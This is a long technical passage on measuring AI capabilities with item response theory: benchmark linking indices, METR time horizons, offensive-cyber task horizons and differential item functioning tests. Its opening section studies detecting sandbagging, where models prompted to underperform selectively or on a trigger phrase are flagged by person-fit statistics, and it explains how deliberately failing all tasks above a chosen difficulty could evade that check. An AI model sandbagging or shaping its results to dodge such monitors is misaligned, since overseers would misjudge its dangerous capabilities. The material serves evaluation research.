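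To test the method, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a system prompt to tell models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They then measured refusals on 196 HarmBench requests. The prompt distorted the score by making the models look safer, just as sandbagging on a capability test would distort it by making a model look weaker. The prompt applied to every request, only to the category in which the model was weakest, or only to requests containing a trigger phrase. The cutoff was an l_z of −0.87, and 10% of the ordinary models fell below it.

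The statistic detected 90% of the runs in which the models changed their behaviour in one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It detected 35% of the runs in which they were more cautious throughout, because those results look much like those of an ordinary model with a different ability. Comparing a model's ability estimate from a 40-item test with its earlier estimate detected 84% of these runs. Together, the two checks detected 94% to 97% of each kind of run.

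In these naive cases, a model followed a simple instruction to behave differently. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not test models trained to underperform or evade detection, and they expect such models to be harder to catch. A model that deliberately failed every task above a chosen difficulty would produce a very orderly record with a high l_z. Comparing its ability with an earlier estimate wouldn't help much either, because a new frontier model has no earlier record and matching its predecessor's ability would not look suspicious.

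A person-fit statistic also needs tasks of varied difficulty. If a model fails every task, there is no pattern of passes and failures to examine, so the statistic is no use on a test of only the most dangerous tasks.

Even a clear flag does not identify the cause, because memorised answers to hard questions, or a filter that blocks easy questions on dangerous topics, can produce the same odd pattern as sandbagging. False alarms are also common at the 10% cutoff. If 2 of 100 models were underperforming selectively, testers could expect to flag both, along with about 10 of the others, and would have to read transcripts or run further tests to tell them apart.

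## Joining many benchmarks into one ability scale

Models are hard to compare across versions of FUSE, and AI testing as a whole has the same problem. Testers stop running a benchmark once models score close to 100% on it, so a model from 2023 may have no test in common with one from 2026. Linking uses shared items or shared models to put results from different tests on one scale.

### How a shared model connects two tests

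In this invented example, the early and late models have no test in common, but the middle model took both.

| Model | Older test | Newer test |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | not tested |
| Middle | 80% | 20% |
| Late | not tested | 60% |

This example assumes that the scores follow the Rasch formula, with each whole test as a single item. The middle model's scores of 80% on the older test and 20% on the newer one have log-odds of 1.39 and −1.39, so its ability is 1.39 logits above the older test's difficulty and 1.39 below the newer test's. The newer test is therefore about 2.8 logits harder. The early model is 0.4 logits below the older test's difficulty, and the late model is 0.4 above the newer test's. Adding these three distances puts the late model about 3.6 logits above the early one. The formula also predicts the two missing scores, about 4% for the early model on the newer test and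 about 96% for the late model on the older one.

This comparison depends on the middle model's scores. If leaked questions had raised its score on the older test from 70% to 80%, the estimated distance between the early and late models would be about half a logit too large. A second shared model would provide a check and show whether the tests have the same slope. If the two shared models were one logit apart on one test and two logits apart on the other, the second test would discriminate twice as sharply. A shared model that scores 0% or 100% on either test is almost useless as a link, because such a score gives only a limit on the distance.

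### From 38 benchmarks to one number

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked 38 benchmarks through 179 models. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. Their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. This is the two-parameter model from item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of an item and an average score in place of a pass or fail. The slope is shallow when a benchmark's tasks vary widely in difficulty, since models then master them a few at a time. Ho and colleagues fitted these values by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values.

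The zero point is arbitrary, as on the Rasch scale. The unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an older, easy benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o has 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

Using whole benchmarks lets analysts include the many tests without published per-question results, but it makes the weights somewhat arbitrary. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, its questions would count twice as much, even though the models hadn't changed.

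The fitted curves explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. The curves were fitted to these same scores, so this mainly shows that one number per model is a fair summary of them. As an outside check, Ho and colleagues compared capability with the time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that a model completes half the time. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Single benchmarks explained a median of 62%. However, capability and time horizon both rise with release date, which would by itself make them correlate strongly.

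The difficulty estimates are least reliable for the hardest benchmarks. Most models score near zero on these, where the curve is flat, and Ho and colleagues think their method therefore overestimates the difficulty. For dangerous tasks, this error is unsafe because it makes onset look further away than it is.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and its revision

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes a regularly updated version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, at 150. These values are arbitrary, like the choice of WinoGrande as the zero point, so a model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130.

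Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 points of ability if the benchmark is WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 if it is ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

In 2026 Epoch replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. A model's published score is the mean of its plausible capability values, with a 90% interval around it. The two reference models have no interval because every other model's uncertainty is measured relative to them.

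The revision also changed how much a small rise near zero counts. Least squares gives a miss of three percentage points the same weight at 2% as at 50%. The new version assumes that scores follow a beta distribution whose spread shrinks towards both ends of the range:

standard deviation = 2s√(m(1 − m)),

where m is the expected score and s is the benchmark's own noise level. If s is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation is 10 points at an expected score of 50% but only 2.8 at 2%. A rise from 2% to 5% is then about as informative as a rise from 50% to 60%, which is an improvement for anyone watching for onset.

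The method still handles scores of exactly zero poorly. The beta distribution can't produce them, so Epoch raises them to 0.1%. The formula doesn't account for the number of tasks behind a score, so a zero on 40 tasks is treated the same as a zero on 4,000, although it is much weaker evidence that the model's true success rate is near zero. Epoch also includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. Under that rule, an index made up only of the most dangerous tasks would leave out every model that fails nearly all of them.

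### Jumps on a latent scale

The scale can still show sudden jumps in ability, even though an S-shaped curve can turn a steady rise in ability into a sudden rise in pass rate. The fit uses no dates, model sizes or compute figures, and each model has its own free value of C, so the method doesn't favour even spacing between successive models.

The index can show a jump in ability that many benchmarks share, but it tends to hide one confined to a single skill. Suppose a new model scores 95% on ARC-AGI and its predecessor scored 5%. With Epoch's slope for ARC-AGI, this requires a gain of 28 points on the index, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A gain of that size should also raise the WeirdML score from about 25% to 75%. If scores on WeirdML and other benchmarks rise as expected, the index will show a jump. If the WeirdML score barely moves, the fit will attribute most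 of the rise on ARC-AGI to noise or to a steeper slope on that benchmark.

A change in the rate of progress is harder to detect than a single jump. Ho and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which the rate of capability growth suddenly doubled. They fitted two straight lines joined at a breakpoint and counted an acceleration when the later line was steeper by a set ratio. With moderate noise, the method detected the doubling within two to three months if the doubling affected all models. But it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases without one, and in up to 54% under some conditions. With a 38% false positive rate, a detection would multiply the odds that a real doubling had occurred by only about 2.6, even if the test never missed one.

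In the real data, the method placed a break in April 2024. Frontier capability rose by 0.35 units per year before the break and 0.69 after, a ratio of 1.95, just under the cutoff of 2. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar acceleration of 90% in the same month on the public index. Given the false alarms, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* provides better evidence. It compares straight and bending trend lines by how well they predict data left out of the fit. A needless bend improves the fit to old data but not these predictions. Three of the four measures, including the ECI, still showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently caused by models trained to reason at length before answering.

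### Claude Mythos Preview on Anthropic's index

Anthropic has its own version of the index, the AECI, which combines Epoch's public data with the company's internal tests. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. In the report released with Claude Mythos Preview, called a system card, Anthropic warns that only a few models and tests connect the internal and public results. An error in that link would shift Anthropic's models relative to everyone else's, so AECI and ECI scores aren't comparable.

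Eight successive frontier models from Anthropic, ending with Claude Opus 4.6, followed a nearly straight line that rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, or about five months of progress at the earlier rate. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, scored 1.0 point above the line, within the error bars. Both distances come from the system card for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 did not count towards the frontier trend because it scored lower than Mythos Preview. A jump at the frontier can therefore coincide with steady progress in the models that most customers use.

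The size of the jump is less certain than its direction. Anthropic divided the slope after a breakpoint by the slope before it and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models was used as the breakpoint. The highest ratio uses Opus 4.6, which came out only two months before Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview had come out two months later, the slope after that breakpoint would have been about half as steep. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy to measure Mythos Preview's ability precisely, and Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

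METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had more data when it examined Anthropic's progress that autumn. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding 19 months, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so the interval understates the uncertainty. Comparing the rates this way also assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress at every level of the scale.

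When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny relays two possible explanations: the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The mix of tests may also matter. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that Anthropic's index may lean heavily on agentic coding tasks. Such an index would rise fastest for a company that concentrates on coding.

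Outsiders can't fully check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk.

Some of the apparent suddenness came from looking only at released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the ratio was about 1.7 before METR added recent internal models and 1.9 afterwards. He argues that someone looking only at the public models could have concluded that Mythos Preview was a single step up with no change in the underlying rate, but that the internal models rule this out. An outside tester who dates onset by public releases may therefore see an abrupt change that looked more gradual inside the company.

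### When one hazardous skill moves on its own

A general index can rise smoothly while one hazardous skill jumps. Suppose a model is scored on 20 equally weighted benchmarks. Its results indicate a capability of 150 on nineteen of them and 175 on the last, a test of cyberattacks. The index will be about 151, and the extra point will look like a month of ordinary progress.

A separate index for each hazardous field reduces this problem. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) links about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a Cyber-ECI. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Seven months is more than the five on Anthropic's general index, but this doesn't establish that cyber capability jumped more than general capability did, because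 the interval includes five and the two trends cover different models.

The Cyber-ECI settled a dispute about whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. Both models scored close to the maximum on several older benchmarks, and some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that really was about level with GPT-5.5. Newer and harder tests, including ExploitBench, separated the April version of Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5.

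Some of these benchmarks score a single attempt, while others count any success in 8, 12 or 16 attempts. Linking can account for much of this difference if each benchmark applies the same rule to every model, because a more lenient rule lowers the benchmark's estimated difficulty.

Missing results are a bigger problem. The index leaves out Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower, AISI's second simulated attack, because AISI had not published the average number of steps completed. The index also barely measures how well models find unknown flaws, as opposed to exploiting known ones, because Epoch found no benchmark of that skill on which models still had room to improve. An attacker needs both skills, so Cyber-ECI could stay steady even if models' ability to find unknown flaws changed suddenly.

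### More than one dimension

The single number also fits some companies' models worse than others. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests software repair. On GeoBench, which requires understanding images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. Greg Burnham of Epoch analyzed nearly the same data and found that two dimensions explained most of the variation. One was general capability. He called the other "Claudiness", a profile of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics that is common among Claude models.

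Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, note that earlier work often found that a few latent abilities were enough to explain performance across benchmarks.

A summer 2026 extension of the ECI gave each model four abilities, which its developers interpreted as abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge, carrying out long tasks as an agent, and performance on older question-answering tests. It predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a single-trait model did. But only 6% of the table of scores was filled in, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities until the developers required human experts to do at least as well as average people on every skill and built in an expectation that each new release in a model family would improve on the last. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups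 and some older models differently.

The biology and chemistry parts of WMDP fell on the scientific axis, together with general science questions and advanced mathematics. This agrees with Ai2's finding that WMDP scores follow general reasoning. Adding axes therefore doesn't guarantee a separate measure of danger, because an axis for hazardous biology can emerge only if models' knowledge of it varies independently of their other scientific knowledge. The analysts also tried a version of the model in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, as a real attack often does, but the calculation did not converge.

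### Keeping the scale fixed as tests change

The fourth axis has little data linking newer models to older ones, because testers last ran its most typical benchmarks on models from mid-2024 or earlier. Newer models' positions on this axis therefore come almost entirely from the analysts' assumptions.

The ECI has a related problem. Epoch re-estimates all its values when new data arrive, so an old model's score can change although the model has not, and a danger threshold set at a particular score would shift in meaning. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues keep earlier values fixed in *Growing Pains*. They first use results from a group of reference models to estimate the properties of individual questions in a few base benchmarks, such as MMLU and a set of maths word problems. When they add a new benchmark, they estimate only the properties of its questions. The old questions serve as anchor items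 that hold the scale in place, on the assumption that they behave the same way for every model.

Fixing the values also preserves their errors. If each new generation of tests links only to the one before, the errors accumulate. With a standard error of 2 points per link and independent errors, five links give a standard error of about 4.5 points, or four months of progress at the pre-Mythos rate on Anthropic's index. Linking directly to the oldest anchor questions avoids this accumulation but gives little information, since frontier models answer nearly all of them correctly. If the anchor questions have leaked into training data, newer models will seem more capable than they are across the whole scale.

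Unlike a student, a saved AI model can take a new test years later without having learned or forgotten anything, so it can serve as an anchor linking that test to older ones. This requires that someone has kept the model's weights and the software to run it, and that the model can answer some of the new questions correctly. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, so neither could link it to an easier test. Testers who expect to need a scale for dangerous tasks would benefit from saving models at many levels of ability and keeping a private set of questions of intermediate difficulty that all of those models have answered.

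## Fixing task difficulty by human completion time

An ability scale can also take its fixed points from outside the test results. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to finish it. Analysts can then state a model's ability as a time horizon, which is usually the length of task, in human time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

### METR's formula

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest are single decisions that take seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, and the longest take about 30 hours. Professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the length t of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. The formula for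 its chance of a pass is

P = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where σ is the logistic function from the previous section. This is the two-parameter item response formula with ability θ = log h and difficulty b = log t. METR takes the difficulties from human times, so analysts need to estimate only two numbers per model, h and the slope β. In the usual two-parameter formula, the slope belongs to the item instead.

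When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and P = σ(0) = 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. For an 80% chance, β(log h − log t) must equal ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. With logarithms to base 2, this gives

log₂ t₈₀ = log₂ h − 1.39/β.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 0.70, so each doubling of task length halves the model's odds of success. Its predicted pass rate on an eight-hour task is 11%.

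In an invented example, a model makes ten attempts at tasks of each of four lengths.

| Human time | Observed passes | Fitted passes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 9 | 9.1 |
| 16 minutes | 7 | 6.8 |
| 64 minutes | 3 | 3.2 |
| 256 minutes | 1 | 0.9 |

The maximum-likelihood fit makes the expected number of passes equal the observed 20 and the expected sum of log₂ t over the passes equal the observed 72. The results are symmetrical around log₂ t = 5, so h is 2⁵, or 32 minutes. The slope is 0.76, which gives an 80% horizon of 9 minutes and a 5% pass rate on an eight-hour task.

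Setting difficulty by human completion time solves several earlier problems. A task that every AI model has failed still has a finite difficulty if someone has timed a person on it. The method needs only a few AI models, because their results don't determine the difficulties. Adding a new model doesn't change the older models' horizons, whereas it can shift their scores on the ECI.

The method still uses pass/fail scoring. Kwa and colleagues converted graded results into passes and failures based on human performance. On the eight-hour machine learning tasks, the pass mark was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours, so a model that got halfway usually scored zero. The horizon rises smoothly mainly because the tasks cover a wide range of lengths.

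### Longer tasks and wider intervals

From 2019 to early 2025, the time horizon of the leading models doubled every 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, expanded the test to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

With the new tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, as estimates for older models dropped and those for newer ones rose. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR attributes the faster trend to a slightly different mix of task difficulty.

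The strongest models are the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. This is the perfect-score problem again, because the test has too few tasks that these models often fail.

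METR's further update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold each year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original rate.

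The update also includes a separately modelled capability index, the MCI, and open-ended tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A one-week horizon therefore describes work with a checkable result. Many steps of a cyberattack have checkable results, since an exploit either runs or doesn't, but planning an attack may require more judgment.

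### Tasks of equal length and unequal difficulty

Tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI model. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range that includes the model's time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always passed about a third of these tasks, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% pass rate at a given length therefore reflects how many tasks a model can do more than its chance of success on each attempt, which limits what an attacker can gain by retrying.

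Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed the data with a Bayesian item response model that gives each task its own difficulty. This difficulty depends on the log of human completion time plus a random component. One standard deviation of the random component is equivalent to a 4.7-fold difference in task length.

This variation lowers the 80% horizon. Suppose a model's odds of passing an average task of length t are h/t. Tasks of each length come in three equally common types: average, as hard as an average task four times as long, and as easy as one a quarter as long. At t = h/4, the pass rates are 80%, 50% and 94%, which average 75%. The average reaches 80% when t is about h/5.75. The 50% horizon stays at h, because the pass rates there are 50%, 20% and 80%, which average 50%.

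Using the larger variation in the real data, Moss estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty but 0.8 minutes for tasks picked at random. Moss concluded that METR's figures at 80% success were too high by roughly an order of magnitude.

Kwa replied in the comments that METR's curve already reflects most of this variation. The part of the curve near one hour is fitted to every attempt at every one-hour task, easy or hard, so the variation flattens the slope and lowers the 80% horizon. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR's figure described tasks of average difficulty. Kwa added that errors in the human times make tasks of equal length look more varied than they are. A statistician who works with METR treated timed and estimated tasks separately in another Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

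The later paper *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) supports METR on this point. It fits an item response model, which also averages over tasks of unequal difficulty, to data from 26 AI models and all 228 tasks. For the strongest AI models, the item response model's success curves nearly match those from a simple logistic fit, which would be unlikely if the simple fit overstated their 80% horizons tenfold.

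Variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length also affects how sudden an onset will look. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet's slope, the average pass rate on tasks of a given length takes just over four doublings of the horizon to rise from 5% to 50%, or about 15 months at the latest rate. Success on a particular task will usually come more abruptly, because part of the gentle slope comes from mixing easy and hard tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated attempts were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected from independent attempts at the fitted pass rates. Someone who used the average curve to forecast the onset of a specific attack would therefore expect too gradual a rise.

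Moss also found that four curves for the growth of ability over time fitted the data up to December 2025 about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The curves were a straight line (steady exponential growth in the horizon), a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. The average forecast date for a one-month horizon was September 2028 with the straight line and November 2027 with the quadratic, while the levelling curve almost never reached one month. Kwa thought that data going back to 2019 would favour the straight line and a slightly faster power law. Moss added the older models, but the four curves still fitted about equally well.

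### Errors in the human times

METR's analysis treats each human completion time as exact, although it often comes from very few people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added uncertainty in these times to the analysis. This widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%, but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes every task look twice as long also doubles every horizon, so it doesn't affect the growth rate.

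The level of the horizon is much less certain. METR averages only successful attempts, which leaves out people who worked for hours and gave up. Counting those attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The choice of people affects the level even more. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make repairs to METR's own software as the staff who maintained it. A "two-hour" attack may therefore take two hours for a competent newcomer but ten minutes for someone who knows the target.

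An error that grows with task length would also change the trend. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

Human time must also predict how difficult tasks are for AI models. On the original tasks, log human time correlated strongly with the models' average success rate, with a magnitude of 0.91. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found a much weaker relation on video-understanding tasks, as did another group on a broad range of economic tasks. Even in software, AI difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so a tenfold longer horizon need not mean the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale. Where human time is a doubtful measure, Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting the estimated abilities directly.

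### Learning difficulty first and converting it to time

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, reversed METR's procedure. They first estimated difficulties from the passes and failures of AI models on several benchmarks, using a two-parameter item response model, and only then compared them with human times. On METR's 170 tasks, the logarithm of human time rose roughly in a straight line with difficulty b:

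log(human time) = slope × b + intercept.

Each additional unit of difficulty multiplied human completion time by about 2.26, so a task three units harder would take a person about 11.5 times as long. The line explained 81% of the variation in log time, which is good evidence that tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI models too. But because the tasks range from seconds to more than a day, the line can fit well overall even if its estimates for individual tasks are several times too high or too low.

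With this line, Liu and colleagues could estimate human completion times on other benchmarks without timing anyone. On the capture-the-flag challenges in CyBench, 92% of the estimates were between half and twice the fastest recorded human solution time. They also found that the horizon doubled about every six months, close to METR's original estimate.

BRIDGE's main limitation for dangerous tasks is that it needs at least one model to have succeeded at them. Liu and colleagues left out every CyBench challenge that no model had solved. They also counted a METR task as a pass only if a model succeeded in at least half its attempts, which hides a rise from 0% to 40%. BRIDGE can estimate human completion times for tasks that some models already pass without timing people on each one, but testers still need to time people on tasks that no current model can do.

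### Rating what a task demands

Human time combines everything that makes a task hard into one number. Measurement layouts instead use a separate rating for how much of each capability a task demands. A statistical model then estimates the level of demand at which an AI model begins to fail. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) uses 18 capabilities, each with demand levels from 0 (not needed) to 5. Most adults could meet a demand at level 1, but only a small minority could at level 5.

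For example, an attempt to deceive an employee might require level 2 in working memory and level 4 in theory of mind (the ability to work out what someone else believes). A model at level 4 in working memory and level 3 in theory of mind would probably fail if its better memory couldn't make up for the shortfall. The profile identifies the missing capability, which a time horizon can't do. Testers could also rate a dangerous task without letting a model attempt it.

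Prunty and colleagues had a language model rate the tasks' demands, which could be circular if the rater shared the blind spots of the models under test. They reply that the rater only applies rubrics written by human experts, and that earlier work found good agreement between such ratings and those of experts. This agreement shows that the ratings are consistent, but to show that the rated demands make AI models fail, testers would need to predict results on new tasks. The method also needs many tasks with different combinations of demands, because it estimates 18 levels per model.

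### Time horizons for cyberattacks

The most direct applications to dangerous capabilities are in offensive cybersecurity. Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to five benchmarks with tasks that take humans from half a second to 25 hours. A later study by Lyptus Research, covered in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, involved ten professional security experts. AISI uses its own tasks, which require models to find and exploit weaknesses. It timed experts on over a third of them and relies on expert estimates for the rest.

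| Study | Success rate | Doubling time | Example of a horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | 50% | About 5 months | 6 minutes for the best models |
| Lyptus Research | 50% | 5.7 months since 2024 | About 3 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex |
| AISI, February 2026 estimate | 80% | 4.7 months since late 2024 | 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The doubling times are similar, but the horizons are not comparable across studies because the tasks and conditions differed. If they were comparable, the rise from 6 minutes to 3 hours in roughly eight months would mean a doubling about every seven weeks, far faster than either study found. In *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) gave each model only one attempt per task and acknowledged this as a weakness, while Lyptus allowed two million tokens per task.

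AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results stay comparable over time. In November 2025, it estimated a doubling time of eight months. Its February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above the trend. AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of faster growth.

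AISI's test has too few hard tasks to settle the matter. Only six take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview passed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 passed five of them every time. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

Yet the same version of Mythos Preview failed 4 of its 10 attempts at The Last Ones, even with up to 100 million tokens. That attack takes an expert less than twice as long as the longest of the six tasks, so length alone may not explain the lower success rate. A time horizon estimated from self-contained tasks could therefore place the onset of full network attacks too early.

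## Testing whether a task favours some models at equal ability

A task shows differential item functioning (DIF) when it is easier for one group of models than for another group of equal ability. The groups might be models from two developers, models trained before and after a test's publication, or models with and without a certain tool. DIF can cause an ability scale to place onset at the wrong point. Suppose some models were trained on a published solution to a capture-the-flag challenge. They will pass that challenge more often than equally able models that weren't, but their success is weak evidence that they could attack a new target.

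Two groups of models can have different pass rates on an item that has no DIF. Suppose strong models pass an item 80% of the time and weak models 30%, in both groups. If group A has eight strong models and two weak ones, and group B has two strong and eight weak, the expected pass rates are 70% and 40%. The gap disappears when testers compare models of equal ability, so the item has no DIF.

### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

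One way to test an item is to fit a logistic regression of passing on ability, group and their product:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃θG,

where G is 0 for models in one group and 1 for models in the other. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, the item has no DIF. If only β₂ differs from zero, the log-odds differ by the same amount at every ability, which is uniform DIF. If β₃ differs from zero, the gap depends on ability, and the DIF is non-uniform. The table shows both kinds for an item with β₀ = −1 and β₁ = 1.

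| Ability | Group 0 | Group 1, uniform DIF (β₂ = 1, β₃ = 0) | Group 1, non-uniform DIF (β₂ = −1, β₃ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 50% | 12% |
| 1 | 50% | 73% | 50% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 88% |

With uniform differential item functioning (DIF), the item is one logit easier for group 1, so onset comes at an ability one logit lower. With non-uniform DIF, the difficulty is the same for both groups but the discrimination is twice as high for group 1, so its onset is more abrupt. Group 1 is then less likely to succeed than group 2 below ability 1 and more likely to succeed above it, and a test that averages over all abilities could miss the difference.

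### The Mantel-Haenszel test

The Mantel-Haenszel test does not use a regression. Testers sort the models into bands of similar ability and compare the groups within each band. In this example, each group has ten models in each band.

| Ability band | A passes | A failures | B passes | B failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| High | 9 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Group A's odds of passing are 2.7 times group B's in the low band and 3.9 times in the high band. The test combines the bands into a common odds ratio,

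α = Σ(A passes × B failures / N) / Σ(A failures × B passes / N),

where N is the number of models in the band. Here this is (32/20 + 27/20) / (12/20 + 7/20), or 2.95 / 0.95, which is about 3.1. The logarithm of 3.1 is 1.1, so the item is about 1.1 logits easier for group A.

Despite its size, this difference could easily be due to chance. If the item had no DIF, group A would be expected to have half the passes in each band, 11 in total. It has 13, and the standard deviation of that number is about 1.4. The usual test statistic is

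(|13 − 11| − 0.5)² / 1.95 = 1.16,

which gives a p-value of about 0.28. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.66 to 14.6, so the item might slightly favour group B or hugely favour group A.

*Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) describes the convention school testers use to classify such results. They multiply the logarithm of the odds ratio by −2.35 and call DIF large if the absolute value of the result is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. The example gives −2.7, but the convention classes its DIF as negligible because the result isn't significantly different from zero. That label is misleading when the groups are small, since the data can't rule out a large effect.

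With the same proportions, the result would need about 92 models instead of 40 to be significant at the 5% level. If testers checked 398 items and divided the 5% equally among the items, they would need nearly 300 models. Maeda and Lu say school tests require hundreds or even thousands of people per group, far more than the number of frontier models any developer has released. Extra attempts by the same models help less than extra models, because repeated attempts don't show how other members of the group would do.

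If group A's models are near the top of a wide band, they may pass more often simply because they are more able. Narrower bands reduce this error but contain fewer models. Maeda and Lu used ten bands, which would be impractical with 40 models.

### Purifying the matching score

Testers usually estimate ability from the same test they are checking, so items with DIF can distort the matching. Suppose a test has ten items, and every model has a 50% chance of passing each. The models in group A then see the answers to four items and always pass those. On average they score 7, while group B's models score 5. A group A model with a score of 7 has passed three of the six clean items, but a group B model with the same score has passed 4.2 of them on average. The clean items therefore seem to favour group B.

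Purification removes this distortion. Testers estimate ability from all the items, test each one for DIF, and drop the flagged items from the ability estimate. They then re-estimate ability and retest every item, including the dropped ones, and repeat this until the set of flagged items stops changing. In the example, dropping the four leaked items leaves both groups with an average of three passes out of six, and the clean items no longer seem to favour either group.

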